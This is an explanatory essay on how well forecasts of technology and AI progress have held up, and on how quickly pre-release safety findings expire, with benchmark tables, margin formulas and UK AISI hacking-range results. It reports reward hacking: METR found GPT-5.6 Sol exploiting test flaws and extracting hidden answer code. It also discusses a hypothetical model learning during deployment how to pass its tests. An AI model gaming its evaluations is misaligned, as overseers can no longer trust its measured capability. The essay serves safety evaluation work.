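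Technology forecasts are closer to that subject, but their record is much harder to interpret. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000, and wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of such forecasts. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that eight experts judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) puts the share that came true at about 45% and concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident, though it acknowledges that their wording is ambiguous. If they had given each innovation a 92% chance, their Brier score would have been about 0.47, far worse than 50–50 guessing. Human hibernation and excavation with nuclear explosives were among the worst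 failures.

The newsletter Cold Takes describes the predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein more favourably, as "mediocre" but not "hopeless". This is a personal judgement, because there was again no quantitative benchmark.

### Fourteen per cent or seventy-six?

Larger reviews of technology forecasts report very different accuracy figures, mainly because they define success differently. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of a forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Expert forecasts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

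A forecast in that study succeeded only if the event came within 30% of the predicted time. For example, an event forecast for ten years ahead had to happen seven to thirteen years after the forecast. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that about 38–39% of the study's forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for eleven years or more.

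Fye and colleagues also compared the forecasts with random guesses. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, quotes their conclusion that long-term forecasts "have a worse success rate than a random guess". Muehlhauser does not find their model of random guessing convincing, and the comparison depends heavily on that model. Suppose an event occurs after 20 years. Under the 30% rule, any forecast between about 15 and 29 years counts as a success. A guesser who picks a random date in the next 30 years has about a 44% chance of success, but this falls to about 13% if the range is 100 years. A success rate of 14% would therefore be far below chance with the first range and roughly equal to chance with the second, and the forecasts themselves don't determine which range is right.

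Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser's employer, paid for a follow-up study of more than 400 long-range forecasts. Carie Mullins, who had worked on the earlier review, completed it in 2018. She treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, which led to some odd verdicts. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. Mullins marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. A 1978 forecast was that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would have jobs in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, but she marked it wrong because the share had reached 55% five years too early.

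This approach is least suited to forecasts that something would not happen. "Fusion power will not be a significant source of energy in 2000" has no arrival date, so it can't be measured against a random guess about timing. Most reassurances about AI have the same form, so even a sound study of arrival dates would provide little evidence about their reliability.

Kott and Perconti's own study, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), is much more favourable to forecasters, putting their accuracy at 76% or better, depending on the definition. Kott and Perconti collected 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the statements, awarding part marks where a technology was only partly as described. A statement counted as true if any developed country had demonstrated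 a qualified system, offered one for sale or put one into even experimental use.

This figure can't be compared with Fye's 14%, because a technology that arrived ten years early would fail Fye's test and pass Kott and Perconti's. The military study also left out vague statements, turned "possible, if research succeeds" into a plain prediction, and had no baseline for how many of the technologies an ordinary engineer in the 1990s would have expected. It didn't count important new technologies that none of the five sources had mentioned. The study is good evidence that people can name some technologies that will exist in 20 years, but it does not measure skill.

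Only one of these technology studies has an obvious chance baseline, and it is very small. Kott and Perconti describe a 1981 exercise in which forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care over the next 30 years. They expected nine to happen and nine not to, and were right about 13. Tossing a coin for each would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty.

### Calibrated because the range is wide

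Economic data allow a cleaner test, because governments have recorded the same quantities for well over a century. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, used 136 series, such as growth, inflation and interest rates, from up to 18 countries. They applied simple statistical methods to the data available at each past date to forecast each series' average over the following 10, 25 or 50 years. Each forecast was a range that should contain the true average 68% of the time.

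The best method depended on the kind of series. Growth and inflation tend to return to a typical level, and a method that assumes a gradual return worked well for them. Interest rates and exchange rates can drift a long way and stay there. The best method for them was a "random walk", which assumes that a series may move up or down from its present value. The table also includes a naive method that predicts that drifting series will stay near their historical average.

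| Series and method | Horizon | How often the 68% range was right (median) | Middle half of the results | Width compared with the naive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning series, gradual return | 10 years | 70% | 61–80% | 1.4 times |
| Returning series, gradual return | 25 years | 66% | 53–78% | 1.5 times |
| Returning series, gradual return | 50 years | 54% | 28–80% | 1.6 times |
| Drifting series, random walk | 10 years | 70% | 58–77% | 2.9 times |
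| Drifting series, random walk | 25 years | 72% | 39–84% | 6.5 times |
| Drifting series, random walk | 50 years | 78% | 44–89% | 12 times |
| Drifting series, naive method | 10 years | 13% | 10–20% | 1 |
| Drifting series, naive method | 25 years | 9% | 6–12% | 1 |
| Drifting series, naive method | 50 years | 4% | 0–12% | 1 |

Lunsford and West conclude that reasonably well-calibrated methods exist for 10 and 25 years but not for 50. There is little data for testing methods at 50 years, since each series contains only about two separate 50-year periods.

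For drifting series at 25 years, the random walk was calibrated because its ranges were six and a half times as wide as the naive method's. It was not especially good at predicting the actual figure, and several other methods may have been more accurate. For returning series at 25 years, the gradual-return method was much better calibrated than the naive method, but typically only 1% better on a score that penalises both wide ranges and misses.

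A long-range forecast about AI can be calibrated in the same way. "AI will cause between zero and a billion deaths over the next 25 years" is probably true, but it would reassure nobody. To make it reassuring, the speaker has to lower the upper limit, which takes knowledge of the subject as well as honesty about uncertainty. The naive method narrowed the range without that knowledge, and it was right only 9% of the time when it was supposed to be right 68% of the time.

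### Does AI meet the conditions for long-range skill?

The proliferation specialists succeeded on a subject that changes slowly. Tetlock and colleagues chose it for that reason, and most countries without nuclear weapons in 1997 still had none in 2022. AI abilities, which reassurances about what AI cannot do depend on, change much faster. On short-range questions, AI systems roughly caught up with superforecasters within about two years. The answers to some related questions, such as which countries can make the most advanced chips, may change slowly enough for long-range forecasting, but they would not show whether AI is safe.

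The specialists also knew which causes to look for. A country that wants a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or a suitable reactor, and satellites can photograph reactors. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the specialists' forecasts might be reproduced by asking whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its existence is threatened, whether alliances or treaties could calm its fears, and whether sanctions, military strikes or offers of help could make it stop. In 1997 one forecaster wrote that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away", and its first test came nine years later. Border specialists had fewer such dependable principles, which may be why their expertise gave them no advantage.

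Nobody has a comparable checklist for an AI catastrophe, because there are no past cases to test one on. Forecasters may do better with AI's abilities. In Albright's review, about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, against less than half in other fields. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, although they could not determine why from their data. But these were mostly forecasts that a technology would arrive. If that record carries over to AI, it supports people who say that AI will gain some ability more than people who say that it will not, and it doesn't help either side predict the harm that would follow.

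The forecasters also benefited from a stable period. Tetlock and colleagues concede that a sceptic could attribute the results to easy questions in a placid period of history. They also found that the most accurate forecasters had come closest to treating the yearly risk as constant. This worked well between 1988 and 2022, but it would make them more vulnerable to error than other forecasters if the risk suddenly rose. There is little reason to expect the yearly risk from AI to stay constant, because developers keep releasing more capable systems and people keep giving them new tasks.

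In the 1997 exercise, the question about nuclear war is the closest equivalent to a claim that AI will cause no catastrophe. Nuclear weapons had at least existed for 52 years by then and had been used twice in war, but the forecasters' scores still could not show who had judged the risk correctly.

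## How have forecasts of AI itself held up?

Most scored forecasts of AI date from 2021 to 2026, when AI was improving fast, and look one to three years ahead. Many concern benchmarks, the standard sets of problems developers use to compare their models. Benchmarks are convenient to forecast because they yield a number on a known date, but their link to safety is indirect.

### One year ahead

In the 2025 AI Digest survey, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the answers with the survey's organisers, describes the respondents as mostly junior AI professionals. They were more inclined to expect fast progress than almost any other group. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an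 outcome as bad as human extinction.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score at the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Real software problems in Python | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking-competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
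| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics problems | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Where the table gives two starting scores, the higher one belongs to o3, which OpenAI announced while people were still answering. On all five benchmarks, the median forecast was closer to the actual result than a forecast of no change, even when the no-change forecast starts from o3's scores. Extending each benchmark's trend would be a harder baseline to beat, but FrontierMath was about a month old and had hardly any trend to extend.

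Some of the accuracy came from errors that cancelled out. On FrontierMath, the median forecast made before o3 was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median forecast made afterwards was about 10% above it. On Cybench, nearly all the errors were in the same direction. Some participants thought the tasks looked hard and did not extend the trend. Others expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, because skill at hacking would bring them more scrutiny.

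The participants also forecast OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were, on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and a 65% chance for model autonomy, which covers abilities such as avoiding shutdown. Both ratings rose. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also rose from medium to high, which the median forecaster had given only a 30% chance. Many participants had argued that models would struggle to devise novel weapons, and Epoch AI accepts this in its analysis. But OpenAI's definition of "high" also covered a model that gave meaningful help to people with only basic training, and few participants expected that.

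A 30% forecast is not wrong just because the event happens. Together, the three forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, almost the same as answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but someone certain that none of the ratings would rise would have scored 1, the worst possible score.

The largest miss was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was partly out of date, since the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many participants assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting figure would still have given only $19.2 billion.

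Participants could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Their ranges contained the true revenue 58% of the time, compared with 70–87% for the five benchmarks.

The State of AI Report, an annual review, provides a longer record. Each edition makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous year's. Of the 69 graded since 2018, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. If partly right predictions count as half, accuracy is 57%. It has not clearly improved over time, at 44% for the 2018 predictions, 60% for those of 2023 and 2024, and 45% for those of 2025.

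These percentages can't be compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss, because the forecasters deliberately pick events that would be unusual. They also give no probabilities, so a Brier score can't be calculated. When they were wrong, they were often too early. For example, in 2023 they predicted that a group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, but this happened later. They were right more often about what AI companies would build and sell (75%) than about investment and geopolitics (38% each).

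In mid-August 2026, a forecaster writing in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence scored ten of their own predictions for the year. In each of five fields, the forecaster had given AI about an 80% chance of managing one task by December and about a 20% chance of managing a harder one. AI had already managed, or probably managed, three of the five easier tasks: finishing a Pokémon game, making a simple visual novel and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Organising a child's birthday party was still in doubt. AI had arguably managed one of the harder tasks, a publishable mathematics paper, because it had proved suitable theorems, though it might not explain them well enough for a journal. It was still far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests.

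The forecaster concluded that AI was passing milestones 30–50% faster than predicted. The count alone isn't enough to prove this. The stated probabilities imply that AI would pass about four easier tasks and one harder task by December, which is compatible with the three easier tasks and one harder task it had passed by August.

### Eighteen months ahead

Todd (2026) compiled 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The errors in these forecasts are larger. Superforecasters and the general public expected progress to be much slower than it was. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

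Many of these forecasts come from a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. In August 2025, Todd told the panel's organisers that he expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more bullish than most of the panel, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and they reached $100 billion by July.

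The panel's experts were further off on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of that forecast. One reader objected that the jump in ability was smaller than the percentages suggest, because 33% was five problems out of 15 and earlier models had between them already solved three.

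Forecasts of task length show a similar result over a much shorter period. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the longest software tasks that a model can complete with 80% success, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a starting point of 1.5 hours on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5, which implies a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That single model supplied most of the progress the panel had forecast for a period of more than eight months. By then superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group. They expected AI to manage eight-hour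 tasks by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030.

The largest forecasting error was probably in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected a wider gap between AI's ability to answer hard questions with known answers and its ability to come up with new ideas.

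Todd gives two reasons why he underestimated the pace of progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about scores in percentage points when progress was closer to proportional. If a benchmark score has just risen from 2% to 4%, a forecaster who adds two points will expect a similar step from 10% to reach 12%, while one who doubles the score will expect 20%. He says his forecasts improved once he had corrected both mistakes, by the end of 2025.

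Some people who expected faster progress than Todd were no more accurate than he was. He says that advances company leaders predicted six months ahead took between six and 18 months. He calls this a small error, but at the upper end, progress took three times as long as they predicted.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within about two years, also overestimated early progress. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had predicted. For example, they had expected a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. In July 2026, they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

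Four months later, they were surprised in the other direction. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI itself caused roughly 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given that much acceleration by November a less than 4% chance. METR's plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and at the low end AI would be multiplying the pace by only about 1.2. If the central estimate is right, some of the field's most bullish forecasters underestimated AI over a period of about three months.

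### Three years ahead

The longest scored record comes from the 2022 tournament that also produced the 0.38% estimate of extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute collected its forecasts between June and October of that year from 169 superforecasters and specialists, and 38 of its 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. Four of the outcomes concern AI's abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened:

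| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same improvement in language models led to all four outcomes, so the superforecasters' errors were closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. Multiplying their probabilities gives about a one in 32,000 chance of all four outcomes, but that calculation assumes the outcomes were independent.

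Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not occur. The no-change rule would have been wrong on all four AI outcomes, so its overall success is not a reason to expect AI to stay as it is. The median of the group's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

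The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. For 2024, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, by a factor of at least thirty. A general habit of underrating new technology therefore does not explain their caution about AI.

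Between 2021 and 2023, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores in a series of contests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews the results. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters still underestimated progress. The best-calibrated forecasts came from the Metaculus community and from Steinhardt himself.

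### The direction of the errors

These results don't form a single trend, because the forecasters differ as much as the horizons do. Errors on benchmarks were small at one year and larger at 18 months, and at three years forecasters had given probabilities of around 10% to what actually happened. But enthusiasts who expected transformative AI by 2030 answered the one-year survey, while superforecasters with a record in geopolitics produced the worst of the three-year results. On FrontierMath, the AI Digest participants expected 40% by the end of 2025. Todd, forecasting about eight months later and for a date a year later, expected only 32%. The earlier forecast was better, which no relationship between accuracy and horizon could explain.

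Most of the large errors across these records were in the same direction. Forecasters underestimated AI progress on Cybench, OSWorld, LiveCodeBench Pro, FrontierMath, task length, open mathematics problems, revenue and all four AI outcomes of the 2022 tournament. The main overestimate on a benchmark was for SWE-Bench Verified, where the 2025 survey was seven percentage points too high. Epoch AI found no convincing reason for that error. Models had collectively solved 87% of the problems at least once, so a higher score was achievable.

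Counting only the forecasts that have already resolved exaggerates this pattern. A forecast that AI will not do something until 2030 can be proved wrong at any time before then, but it can't be proved right until 2030. The long-range forecasts that have resolved are therefore mostly ones where AI arrived early, while those that expected progress too soon can't be scored until their dates arrive. The August scoring of the 2026 predictions had the same bias. Questions that have reached a fixed date are a fairer sample. In the 2025 survey, AI beat the median forecast on four of five benchmarks, barely on two of them but by 13 points on OSWorld and 20 on Cybench. These results still show underestimation, but less than Todd's examples suggest.

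All of these forecasts also cover the same few years. If AI progress had stalled in 2024, most of them would have overestimated it, as Kahn and Wiener did in their 1967 list of innovations. The record is good evidence of how people forecast while progress is accelerating, but it doesn't guarantee that they will underestimate AI in the 2030s.

Underestimating the pace of AI progress, though, has very different consequences from overestimating it. "AI cannot do this yet" is usually true when somebody says it, but it is reassuring only if the ability stays out of reach long enough for people to prepare. Relying on it therefore means forecasting slow progress, the kind of forecast that has failed most often. When such a forecast fails, the ability exists before the safeguards do. When people expect an ability too soon, they usually spend money and effort earlier than necessary, though they may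 also hold back a useful product.

One example from biology has direct consequences for safety. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters predicted when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most said after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

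The experts' median estimate had been a 0.3% chance per year of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. If AI could match the virologists, their median estimate was 1.5%. The lower figure therefore depended on AI not gaining that ability for years, and by the experts' own reasoning it was about five times too low soon after they gave it. They also thought that safeguards could undo most of such an increase.

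### Why effects are harder to forecast than scores

Forecasts of what AI does in the world have erred in both directions, and sometimes by more than forecasts of benchmarks:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, end of 2025 | 2% | about 0.6% |
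| Novices completing three virology-related laboratory tasks with AI help, 2025 | 27% | 5.2% |
| Change in the time experienced programmers need when they may use AI, early 2025 | 24% less | 19% more |

Forecasters made opposite mistakes on the virology test and a laboratory trial. In the trial, run by the nonprofit Active Site, 153 novices attempted tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others could also use AI models from the summer of 2025, several of them without their biological safeguards. Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the results with forecasts from 77 people in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to finish all three core tasks in eight weeks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

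Models of about the same generation as one that had matched top virologists on paper thus gave beginners no measurable help in the lab. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, since the percentages correspond to roughly five people in one group and four in the other. But any benefit was clearly smaller than forecasters had expected, so their error here was on the side of alarm. This time superforecasters came closest, with a median forecast of 16% for the AI group, and virologists did worst, at 40%. After seeing the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

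Benchmark scores are easier to forecast than real-world effects because earlier scores are public, the tasks stay mostly the same, and companies work hard to raise the numbers. Epoch AI adds that the tasks are unusually tidy, with quick feedback and little happening in parallel, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code. A real-world effect requires the same ability, but people also have to adopt the tool, learn when to trust it and carry out whatever steps the model can't. Forecasters have little data on any of these, so they can be roughly right about a model and still not know what people will do with it.

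Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026, and he finds that there was none. This gives some support to people who accept that AI is improving but doubt that its effects will arrive as quickly. Revenue is the exception, because customers paid for AI far sooner than even enthusiasts expected.

Reassurance about AI's effects can also go out of date. The programming figures in the table come from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a randomised trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had also predicted a clear time saving. When METR (2026) repeated the trial with AI from late 2025, developers from the original group took about 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less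 to 9% more. Newly recruited developers saved about 4%, and that margin also included no effect. METR thinks the true gains could be much larger, because the developers and tasks that benefited most may have been missing from the experiment.

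## How long does a safety finding about one model stay true?

Before releasing a model, a developer usually tests whether it can do something dangerous, such as break into a company's network or help a beginner make a pathogen. If the developer finds that it can't, that finding applies to one set of trained parameters, working with particular tools and a limited budget, on the day of the test. The finding stays true for those conditions, but it can go out of date when people use it as a forecast about next year.

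A stronger successor is the most obvious reason for such a forecast to fail, but the same model can also become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per task in its standard set of hacking tasks. The limit keeps results comparable over the years, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the results therefore understate what models can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and also solved the sixth on every attempt once the limit was removed.

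Developers may also keep improving a model after testers report on it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 the Anthropic model could not finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on a network with industrial equipment. A newer version of the model later finished it in three of ten attempts.

Wider access can undermine a safety finding even if the model doesn't change. Suppose that safeguards stop 99.9% of misuse attempts, and that the attempts are independent. If ten people try once each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%. If 10,000 people try once each, at least one success is almost certain, although the developer could truthfully report the same 99.9% rate.

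Most testing also assumes that a model does not learn while people use it. Developers currently freeze a model's parameters before testing and releasing it, so users get the same model that was tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes what could happen if parameters kept changing during use. A coding assistant might pick up hacking techniques from security researchers. It might also learn to refuse fewer requests, because people who object to a refusal often turn out to have a legitimate purpose. Continuous testing would not fully solve the problem, since the assistant could learn from the tests how to pass them. This kind of learning had not reached leading models on a large scale by January 2026, so for now it threatens future findings more than current ones.

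### The margin calculation

Developers often set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A finding that a model is below a threshold is more useful if it includes how far below. Suppose that ability must grow by a factor M to reach the threshold, and that it doubles every d months. After t months it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d). Setting that equal to M gives

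margin in months = d × log₂(M)

| Growth needed (M) | Margin if d = 3 months | Margin if d = 4 months | Margin if d = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| 4 times | 6 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| 10 times | 10 months | 13 months | 23 months |
| 100 times | 20 months | 27 months | 47 months |

If ability doubles every four months, even a model that falls short of the threshold by a factor of 100 has a safety margin of little more than two years. Doubling that factor would add only one doubling time, or four months.

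Task length is the most widely used measure of ability for this purpose. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates how fast it has grown for software tasks that models complete half the time. AISI made its own estimates for hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and calculated a trend from METR's software results at the same success rate. The firm Lyptus Research worked with ten security professionals to apply METR's method to hacking, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

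| Tasks | Source of estimate | Period | Doubling time | Duration of a fourfold margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | METR | since 2019 | 196 days | 13 months |
| Software | METR | since 2023 | 131 days | 9 months |
| Software | METR | since 2024 | 89 days | 6 months |
| Software | AISI, from METR's results | since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 8 months |
| Hacking | AISI, November 2025 | not stated | 8 months | 16 months |
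| Hacking | AISI, February 2026 | since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 9 months |
| Hacking | Lyptus Research | since 2019 | 9.8 months | 20 months |
| Hacking | Lyptus Research | since 2024 | 5.7 months | 11 months |

About four months is a reasonable current figure for software, although none of these estimates includes models from the second half of 2026. In both fields, the trend is faster when calculated from a later start date.

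An error in d changes how long the margin lasts by the same proportion. In November 2025, when AISI's estimate of d for hacking was eight months, a fourfold margin would have seemed to last until March 2027. Under the February estimate, the same margin, still counted from November, would have ended in late August 2026. Three months of new evidence made the end date more than six months earlier. The next two models AISI tested, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were also well ahead of the new trend.

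By contrast, if M is wrong by a factor of k, the date moves by d × log₂(k) months, however large the margin is. Correcting a twofold overestimate of M therefore brings the date forward by one doubling time, which is a minor change for a hundredfold margin but removes a twofold margin.

Errors of that size are common. When METR revised its set of tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for an early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed.

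The error can be much larger when a model cheats. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. Sol's task length was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

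Suppose a developer had set a threshold at 45 hours, about four times the lowest estimate of 11 hours, and that task length doubles every four months. The margin would last eight months if the 11-hour estimate were right, but if the 71-hour estimate were right, AI would have passed the threshold two and a half months earlier. Even the 11-hour estimate had a 95% range of 5 to 40 hours, which corresponds to a margin of between three weeks and 13 months.

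METR did not consider any of the three figures a reliable measure of Sol's ability. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, partly because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. The judgement is sensible, but it relies on the trend to estimate Sol's present ability as well as that of its successors.

The tests have also become too easy. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Of the 31 tasks in the revised set that take eight hours or more, only five have measured human times, and the rest have estimates. Models also succeed so often on AISI's hacking tasks without the token limit that AISI can't calculate a task length.

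The formula also assumes steady doubling. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that speeds up towards infinity. If doubling did speed up, a margin would run out sooner. For example, if the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, a sixteenfold margin would last just under 14 months instead of 16.

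Expressing the threshold as a number is often the hardest part. Developers usually define thresholds by the harm a model could help to cause, and nobody knows how many hours of task length correspond to the ability to help with, for example, a serious attack on a power grid. AISI accepts that its trend does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold. A margin calculated from task length is therefore best used to schedule the next test, well before the margin is expected to run out.

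### Eight months of hacking tests

AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks, show how quickly a finding can expire. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. It said then that it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

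AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The new network had stronger security than the earlier ones and, unlike them, no weakness that its designers had planted for a model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results.

| Reported | Model | Network | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
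| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | none |
| Later in 2026 | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Later in 2026 | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | all 11 finished runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

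Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the model's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If somebody had tested Sol on Zero Energy in July and announced that OpenAI's models could not break into a hardened network, that claim would have been out of date within about four months, less time than it took to build the network.

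OpenAI's own ratings changed just as quickly. In July, its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated Sol "High" for hacking. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it rated the model "Critical", the next level up.

In the December test, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. The result therefore does not show that the public versions can attack any company. It is still possible to claim that OpenAI's safeguards will stop ordinary users, but much harder to claim that the models lack the ability, so the reassurance now depends on the safeguards and on who has access.

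### A laboratory trial and a later rating

The evidence is less clear in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory trial in which AI gave 153 novices no measurable help. The study came out in February 2026, when its mid-2025 models were more than six months old. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled every 4.2 months, it would have roughly tripled in seven months, though nobody knows how much that helps a beginner at a laboratory bench.

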